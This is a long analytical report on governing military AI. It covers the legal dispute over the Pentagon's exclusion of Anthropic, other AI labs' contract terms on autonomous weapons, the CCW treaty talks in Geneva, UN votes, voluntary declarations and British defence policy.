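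The rulings conflict more on the facts than on the statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, since that law requires an adversary. But the courts gave opposite explanations of why the government acted, even though both exclusions came from the same dispute and Hegseth signed them on the same day.

Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful, whether Claude is reliable enough to control one, or how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose any supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its bans to a military contract. The appeals ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude. Defence contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW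 Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are limited evidence, and the court does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

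### What the other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The part OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes but rules out using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

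Google has not published its contract. According to press accounts in April, the contract permits any lawful government purpose and states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. xAI, Elon Musk's company, reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February and has no public weapons exclusion of its own. Employees of OpenAI and Google nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

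OpenAI's clause looks like Anthropic's ban but depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each strike, so there may be few cases in which "Department policy requires human control" in the sense most readers would expect. When asked about the worry that the rules could change, OpenAI said its contract refers to them as they stood when it signed. The published text cites the January 2023 directive by date where it covers testing, but gives no date in its wording on human control.

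Suppose the Pentagon rewrites the directive so that a loitering munition that picks its own targets no longer needs senior approval. The effect would depend on the type of clause in the supplier's contract:

| Clause on autonomous weapons | Under the 2023 directive | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | The munition can't use the model | The munition can't use the model |
| Follow the 2023 directive, cited by date | Use allowed after senior approval | Senior approval still needed |
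| Follow whatever policy requires | Use allowed after senior approval | Use allowed without it |
| Any lawful use | Use allowed after senior approval, because the directive binds the Pentagon anyway | Use allowed without it |

The last two rows are the same, so a clause that follows current policy adds no limit on what the Pentagon may do. But if an office skipped a required review, the supplier could complain of a breach of contract, whereas the directive gives outsiders no such right. The supplier would first have to find out about the breach, and it may see very little on classified systems. Anthropic, for example, could not view the Pentagon's prompts.

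Technical limits may matter more than the wording. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters running and involve staff with security clearances. A small munition that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a message to his staff, but he was writing about a rival hours after his own company lost its place at the Pentagon. Outsiders can't check how well the filters work.

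### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

The White House made its position in the dispute general policy on 5 June with NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Under NSPM-11, a supplier must not be able to disable or alter a fielded AI system without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy.

The rule on disabling systems would have changed little for Claude because, according to Lin's findings, Anthropic already could not disable it. The rule matters more for a company that runs the model on its own cloud or updates its own filters, since tightening a filter during an operation could count as altering the system. The rule is reasonable because an unannounced change can make a tested system behave in untested ways, but it also takes away suppliers' quickest response to misuse. In 2025 Microsoft disabled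 services for an Israeli defence ministry unit on its own authority. A supplier bound by NSPM-11 could not do that to the Pentagon without permission.

Ending a firm's contracts is a milder penalty than the supply-chain exclusion Anthropic received, which also keeps a company out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one disagreement should not be enough for termination, but much depends on whether officials count refusing a contract term as acting against the policy. NSPM-11 binds federal agencies and applies to suppliers through their contracts, and a later president could revoke it. It did not replace the 2018 act, so the Pentagon can still impose the harsher penalty that the appeals court upheld.

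### Whether suppliers should set limits at all

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company can also add to its list of forbidden uses, and the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If each supplier had its own list, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

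Congress has not passed a law that says when a weapon may choose its own target or how much human judgement that requires. Permitting "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the question mostly to a directive that the secretary can rewrite. The Pentagon could argue that, without such a law, the decision belongs to officials who answer to an elected president. That seems right about who commands the military, and Amodei agreed in his public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

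But that does not mean a company must sell its product for every use. If a supplier states its limits before signing, as Anthropic did with its written bans, the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another model. A supplier has something much closer to a veto if it can switch off a system or reinterpret its terms during a war. The phone call that Michael described would also have been closer to a veto, although its purpose would have been to get an exception to a ban that the Pentagon had already accepted.

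The freedom to buy elsewhere also limits what such terms can achieve. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude guide a weapon and a competitor agrees to supply its own model, the weapon still gets built. Anthropic's refusal had some value because it kept a model the company considered unreliable out of that role, but it could not require human judgement in weapons that use other companies' models. A statute could impose that requirement on every supplier.

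## The Geneva talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss an international rule on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an "instrument", but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The talks largely do not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender.

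### How the convention works

The CCW regulates weapons only through protocols that states attach to it. The existing ones cover mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, fragments that X-rays can't detect, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that ratified it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because it banned a weapon before armies had fielded it widely, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined.

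The parties decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. Any single country can therefore block an agreement, as the Associated Press noted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. If 127 parties wanted to ban weapons that target people and one objected, the chair would have to drop the ban or lose the whole text. Delegations know this, so they spend most of the bargaining saying in advance which sentences they could not accept.

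A state can have reason to block a protocol even though it could decline to join. The protocol would give other governments a standard for judging every state's weapons, and its rules could eventually bind states that hadn't joined, as customary law.

The same rule gives each state power over procedure. At their 2025 meeting, the parties disagreed over observers and over whether to meet informally, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks.

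One strong argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform for the subject and Britain calls it "uniquely suited", according to the transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A modest rule that the United States, Russia and China obeyed would cover more of the world's autonomous weapons than a strict one that none of them accepted.

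### From the first meetings to a draft

The talks began informally in 2014. A review conference in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the parties and works by consensus. The group first met in 2017 and in 2019 agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, they underscore that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans cannot delegate responsibility for compliance to machines. Other principles call for legal reviews of new weapons, protection against hacking and theft, and a responsible chain of command. They also discourage treating machines as people and hampering peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify what a person must know or do before a weapon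 strikes.

By the next review conference, in December 2021, sixty-eight states had called for a legal instrument, but sources told Reuters that Russia, India and the United States were among those opposing a new treaty, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, which it thought would help clarify what international law requires. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the conference sent the subject back to the experts.

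In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific job, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). States could thus discuss the content of an agreement without first deciding whether it would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it over three years of talks, which included 30 days of formal meetings.

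Support for treaty negotiations grew quickly near the end of the talks. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported 76 states by September 2026, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 made up 55 percent of the convention's 128 parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach a decision by consensus.

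### The elements of September 2026

The group adopted its report on the last night of its mandate. The official date is Friday 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday, after the chair announced that they would "stop the clock".

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets out a draft working definition, which diplomats call a "characterization". It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets the definition if an operator sets the parameters of the target or if it is used only to damage objects. An earlier version said only "select and engage", the two functions that the Pentagon's definition also uses. Adding "identify" was one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical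 Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The third function can narrow the definition, since a government might argue that its weapon only selects among objects that people have already identified.

Before the group adopted the definition, in den Bosch explained for the record how delegates should read it, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them. He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which works much like the Pentagon's "specific target group". A weapon limited to a particular formation can fall outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose that formation themselves. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it selects which members to hit, the definition still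 covers it.

The prohibitions come next. The December 2025 draft would forbid any use of autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. It would forbid their use where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires, and it repeats the ban on attacking civilians. Weapons that pass these tests remain lawful under restrictions. The draft asks states to:

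- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- make sure the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- review it legally, test it in realistic simulations and train the people who use it.

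The adopted report keeps the main structure, with a definition, prohibitions, measures on human control, steps to reduce risk and rules on accountability. Several parts of the drafts did not survive:

| Subject | In the drafts | In the report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States would refrain from both, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Paragraph deleted |
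| Design and development | Developers would have to take the prohibitions into account | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations when people assess an attack | Reference removed |
| Body of law | International law, humanitarian law in particular | Humanitarian law only |
| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | References removed |

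The need for consensus weakened the text by removing its paragraph on making and transferring weapons. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that he was cutting the whole paragraph because some delegations refused the word "shall", which sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the cut. Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

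Losing the technical terms may matter more. The report instead asks that people be able to understand how autonomous weapons are used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A maker could meet that request with test results, for example by showing that an image model rarely mistakes a bus for a tank in good light. A traceability requirement would also have called for a way to find out afterwards why the weapon struck a particular bus. Without that, an investigator has much less evidence for establishing what the person who activated the weapon could have known.

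### What the text says about human control

The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. It also says that a human should assess the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command. According to the chair, the adopted version refers to control and human judgement and still lists measures for exercising them. Human Rights Watch considers this one of the report's positive features.

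The wording is about as open-ended as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and choosing an area and a time limit could again be enough to satisfy it. On 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also reads each "must" in the text as repeating duties that a state already has, which for Turkey do not include those in Additional Protocol I.

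A Lieber Institute commentary, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that the report does little more than restate humanitarian law. This seems right about the prohibitions, since the law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The drafts' limits on area, duration and learning are more specific than anything in the Geneva Conventions, but they are worded as recommendations, with "should". They also resemble what the Pentagon already asks for. An American loitering munition that hunts launchers inside a fixed area for 40 minutes would be an autonomous weapon under the group's definition, and the US Army could probably field it without breaching any of the elements.

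### One drone, two definitions

China has long described autonomous weapons much more narrowly. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2022 it used largely the same list to define "unacceptable" systems, and it classed systems that remain under human control as acceptable.

Suppose a navy buys a drone that patrols 20 kilometres of coast for an hour and dives at any vessel that matches the profile of a missile boat. Engineers fixed its software before delivery. An operator on shore can call it back but does not have to approve the attack. The group's definition covers it, because the drone can identify, select and engage a boat by itself. Under the Chinese description the result is different:

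| Characteristic in China's description | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Carries enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Not while the operator can call it back |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions, scenario or target | No |
| Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |

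Without its recall button, the drone would meet the second and third tests but still fail the last two. Since China presents the five as features that such weapons have together, a treaty based on them would not cover the drone. It would cover only a machine that nobody can stop, that kills without distinction and that develops beyond its instructions. Existing law forbids using such a weapon, and few commanders would want one. China could therefore support such a ban and go on developing nearly everything its armed forces might use.

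The drone would probably fall outside the group's definition if its software allowed it to attack only three boats that a patrol aircraft had just followed out of harbour, because those boats would be a specific group that people had picked. If the drone also had the hunting mode, the definition would seem to cover it whichever mode the crew used that day, because the test is what the system can do.

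China joined the consensus on the report in September and welcomed it. The definition is expressly open to change, so China can still argue for a narrower one when drafting starts.

### What each side wants, and why

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which Switzerland summed up during the talks as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others. It is a compromise between a total ban, which would cover the ship's guns that shoot down missiles, and general principles, which would restrict very little. The hard part is deciding which systems to prohibit.

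The ICRC would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It argues for the second ban in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to adopt these weapons once armies have them, though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire them too.

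For the second tier, the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are military objectives regardless of their current use, whereas a bus that is a lawful target while soldiers are using it may be carrying schoolchildren an hour later. An earlier draft contained the ICRC's restriction, but the chair's draft of July 2026 contained neither that restriction nor the ban on targeting people. After the November conference, the ICRC was still asking states for that ban.

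The ICRC's argument about people is persuasive for towns and most ground fighting, but weaker for a sealed military zone with no civilians, where the remaining danger is to soldiers trying to surrender. States that oppose the ban can say that commanders should judge such cases one by one. The ICRC in effect answers that commanders would often judge wrongly, and that a simple rule is easier to check than thousands of judgements.

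Russia sees no convincing reason for any new restriction. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully, that autonomous weapons can make attacks less harmful, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He accepted that human control matters for compliance with the law. But if each state defines control for itself, no government can say that another state has too little.

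The United States agrees with Russia that existing law is a sufficient basis, though it engages more with the details. According to the Lieber Institute, it has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". On 3 September an American delegate described the remaining work as technical and said the text should distinguish statements of existing law from everything else. This is a reasonable concern, because a sentence that presents a new rule as existing law could later be used against a country that never accepted the rule. But according to Human Rights Watch, the United States and Russia also insisted on changes to widely supported provisions and weakened the text.

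Israel has argued in earlier rounds that humanitarian law is adequate and that autonomy may help commanders comply with it. India considers a binding treaty premature, wants the subject to stay within the CCW, and has asked that new controls not widen the technology gap between states.

The claim that existing law suffices is strongest for plainly indiscriminate weapons, which nobody disputes are illegal. It is much weaker on how much a user has to know. The duty to take feasible precautions sets no specific limit on how long a weapon may search before a commander must look again, or on how many strikes one assessment can cover. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". An officer from one country might let a weapon search for 40 minutes and an ally's officer might allow 40 hours, both believing they were within the law.

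### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Russia wanted a new mandate for the group as a "forum for discussions", while Austria said that another round of deliberation would solve nothing.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters account relayed by Khaama Press. Advocacy groups told the Associated Press that most of the obstruction came from Russia.

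The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reported that the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The seven had wanted the legal form decided at the start, but under the compromise that decision comes at the end.

The change of verb still matters, because until 2026 the group could only formulate "elements", and now it has to produce the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open. She also acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving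 faster than diplomacy.

An instrument need not be a treaty. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* gives an earlier list of options, including a binding agreement, a political declaration and a technical document compiling existing law. The new mandate seems to allow all three. A government that opposes new law can therefore take part for two years, soften each paragraph in exchange for its consent, and still refuse to make the text binding in 2028. Governments that want binding rules can't stop this, but by then they will have a complete draft for the first time.

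### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and all UN member states have a seat there, including those outside the CCW. Its non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons show how isolated the opponents are:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
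| 79/62, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Two days of informal consultations in New York |
| 80/57, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text some weeks before the full Assembly. In 2024 it voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). In October 2026 the committee approved a new resolution, with 163 states in favour. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

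Support has hardly changed since 2024, though the requests have become more ambitious. Opposition has grown slightly. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted no in 2024, and the United States and Israel had joined them by the end of 2025.

Support for any particular treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest, because a state can vote for "future negotiations" and then disagree about every clause. By September 2026, only 76 states had endorsed negotiations based on the Geneva text, less than half the number that voted for resolution 80/57. Highly militarised states also shape the resolutions before the vote. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a small number of them demanded changes that significantly reduced the scope of that year's resolution. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who was central to the resolution,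 regretted that it authorised only two days of talks.

### A treaty without the objectors

Campaigners have wanted a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none" for years, and one of several ways to get one is a little-used procedure in the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference to consider it if a majority of the parties agrees. Seventy parties already support negotiations, more than the 65 needed for a majority. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus. Supporters could therefore open the conference without Russia's consent, but Russia might still be able to block the protocol's adoption.

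The General Assembly could also start negotiations or adopt a finished text. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. If a complete Geneva draft is blocked in 2028, its supporters could do the same.

The third way is for willing states to negotiate by themselves. After the 2021 review conference failed, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called on committed states to lead a process outside the CCW, like those that had produced bans on landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them, so Canada invited governments to write a ban, which 122 states signed in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, bombs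 and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions were completed quickly, in about 14 and 15 months. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Still, the bans had some influence in countries that did not join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after the political climate had made sales difficult.

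That influence has limits when a war makes the weapon useful. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. That year, all three Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than one on landmines. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but autonomy can be a software setting on a drone that also works under an operator's control, and the drone looks the same from outside in both modes. Verification would have to rely on test records, software logs and national reporting, which states guard closely. Turkey has already put on record that nothing in the September report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

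By the 1990s the big armies regarded anti-personnel mines as useful but replaceable, whereas the Pentagon is planning a command around autonomous systems. Most of the likely first members of an outside treaty don't build the most advanced autonomous weapons, so the treaty would do little for people attacked by countries that do.

The treaty would still have practical consequences. Belgium was one of the seven states behind the November proposal and is a member of NATO, so its forces might have to fight beside Americans using weapons the treaty forbade. The cluster-munition treaty faced the same problem and allows members to take part in operations with states outside it. Companies in member states might have to stop supplying parts for the banned weapons. Even with 80 members, a clear ban on targeting people would give lawyers and journalists a rule to judge other armies by, whereas a consensus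 text of 2028 might require only "context-appropriate" judgement.

Supporters of a treaty can spend 2027 and 2028 drafting in Geneva while keeping another forum in reserve. A credible threat to leave may improve the Geneva text, because a government that dislikes a treaty has more reason to compromise when its veto would only move the negotiations to a forum where it has no veto.

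## Voluntary declarations and allied military policies

Any party to the Geneva talks can block a text, and the talks cover only autonomous weapons. Supporters of a voluntary declaration can publish it even if other states object, and it can cover all military AI, including software that ranks targets. The United States issued its own declaration in 2023, and governments have since produced further texts at three international summits. Britain, France and NATO also have policies on military AI, and the British policy binds the defence ministry's own staff.

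### The American declaration

The United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) notes that it has no legal force. The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures. States that endorse it should:

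- have their armed forces adopt and apply the principles;
- take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI within international law;
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences, including weapons;
- reduce unintended bias;
- make sure that staff take appropriate care in developing and using AI;
- use methods, data and documentation that their own defence staff can audit;
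- train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias;
- give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- test it within those uses throughout its life;
- build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that misbehaves.

Every measure in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* says what states "should" do, so the declaration's entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, overstates the text by saying it "requires" states to act. Endorsing governments also undertake to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and no outside body reviews that decision.

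The declaration sets a weaker standard for human control than the Pentagon's directive. The February version included "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the measure on care. The November version dropped those words and a sentence on nuclear weapons. It kept a general statement that armed forces should use AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". That phrase was already in the February opening, which beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces. The phrase excludes very little, because an officer who sends out a drone to find its own targets is still part of a chain of command.

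The United States had to change almost nothing to endorse the measures, because they closely follow the Pentagon's existing principles. A country with no policy on military AI would have to do more. If its defence ministry wanted to buy a foreign drone with image recognition, for example, it would have to get documentation that its own staff could audit, and find out whether anyone had tested the drone in the terrain where its army planned to fly it.

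The number of countries endorsing the declaration rose from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023). The U.S. State Department's list (2023) includes Japan, South Korea, Britain and Turkey, which have large defence industries, but also Liberia, Malawi and San Marino, which have little military AI for it to restrict. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel are not on the list.

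By March 2024 the declaration had 54 endorsers, and the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at a first plenary meeting. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. There is little sign that the United States still promotes the declaration. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn the American endorsement, but since late 2025 it has opposed or stayed away from the main international efforts with similar aims.

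### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same week that the United States presented its declaration. South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. Each summit ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | On the human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
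| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Safeguards and human oversight, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No | Appropriate human involvement, with measures on judgement and control over the use of force |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command |

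The Hague text is unusually direct about the weakness of oversight. One Israeli officer who worked with Lavender described having 20 seconds for each name, which gave him a kind of oversight but no time to use it. The Seoul text was the first of the three to link human involvement to control over the use of force, and it lost China's support.

The A Coruña text contains 20 principles. They cover human responsibility, risk assessment, testing and training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. States should also share information on how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", an exception under which a government can withhold nearly everything.

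Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration on the day. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45. RSIS considered it crucial that neither the United States nor China had signed, because at least one of them had supported each earlier text.

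Some governments may have hesitated for reasons that had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about where the relationship was heading, made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. The list of signatories fits this explanation fairly well. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia endorsed the American declaration in 2023 but are missing from the Spanish list. Poland is missing too, and all four depend heavily on American protection against Russia. But Finland, Romania and Ukraine also depend on that protection, and they signed.

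The summits have had some results besides the texts. The Dutch government used the first one to launch an expert commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025). After the A Coruña summit, RSIS doubted there would be a fourth and argued that any successor would have to do more than produce another document. Supporters have since planned a fourth summit for Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

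### The General Assembly's second track

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, through resolutions separate from those on autonomous weapons. The first, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. This is therefore the main UN process in which governments can discuss programs such as Lavender and Maven, which the Geneva text leaves out.

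The United States was among the sponsors of that resolution, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* contrasts the American votes in 2024 and 2025. The second resolution asked for little more than a three-day meeting, so the United States is very unlikely to have opposed it because of its burdens. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

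The sponsors deliberately asked for little. In the 2025 debate, they said they wanted to proceed step by step because some states were still developing national policies, and that they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a UN transcript. Asking for little has kept the majorities large, but it also means that a government can vote for the resolution every year without accepting any limit on its own armed forces.

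UN members met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI, without the United States. Participants discussed Maven's role in the strikes on Iran, and many said that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgement. Their proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. One of the milder proposals was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure and that participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful.

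*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says there is a chance to bring the scattered initiatives into one permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult. In the October debate, the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", PressAfrik reported. The sponsors went ahead without the United States, and *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that the UN had adopted a third resolution by early November. At that time of year, this usually means that the First Committee has voted but the full General Assembly has not.

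### British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) does not rule out AI in weapons, but says that weapons able to find, choose and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A frigate's captain who sets the ship's guns to fire at anything that comes within five kilometres faster than a certain speed may therefore have met the British standard before any missile appears. The same arrangement would be harder to justify for a drone over a town, where the objects that fit a target profile change constantly and there is usually time to ask someone.

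The phrase left officers to work out what counts as appropriate. In September 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked how the ministry would turn it into operational guidance on particular weapons and practices, as Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records. The most detailed public rules came two years later in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024). Defence staff must follow the directions in the first part of a Joint Service Publication (JSP), so *JSP 936* has similar force to the Pentagon's directive. It applies to far more systems, because it covers AI throughout defence. One example in the foreword is decision-support software that speeds up operational planning.

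AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human centricity means considering a system's effects on everyone, including civilians. The instruction also sets requirements for governance, quality, safety, security and assurance (gathering evidence that a system does what its developers claim). The ministry also wants assurance that commercial suppliers' products are safe and reliable. According to *Principles into Practice*, commanders need staff who are suitably qualified to work with the system.

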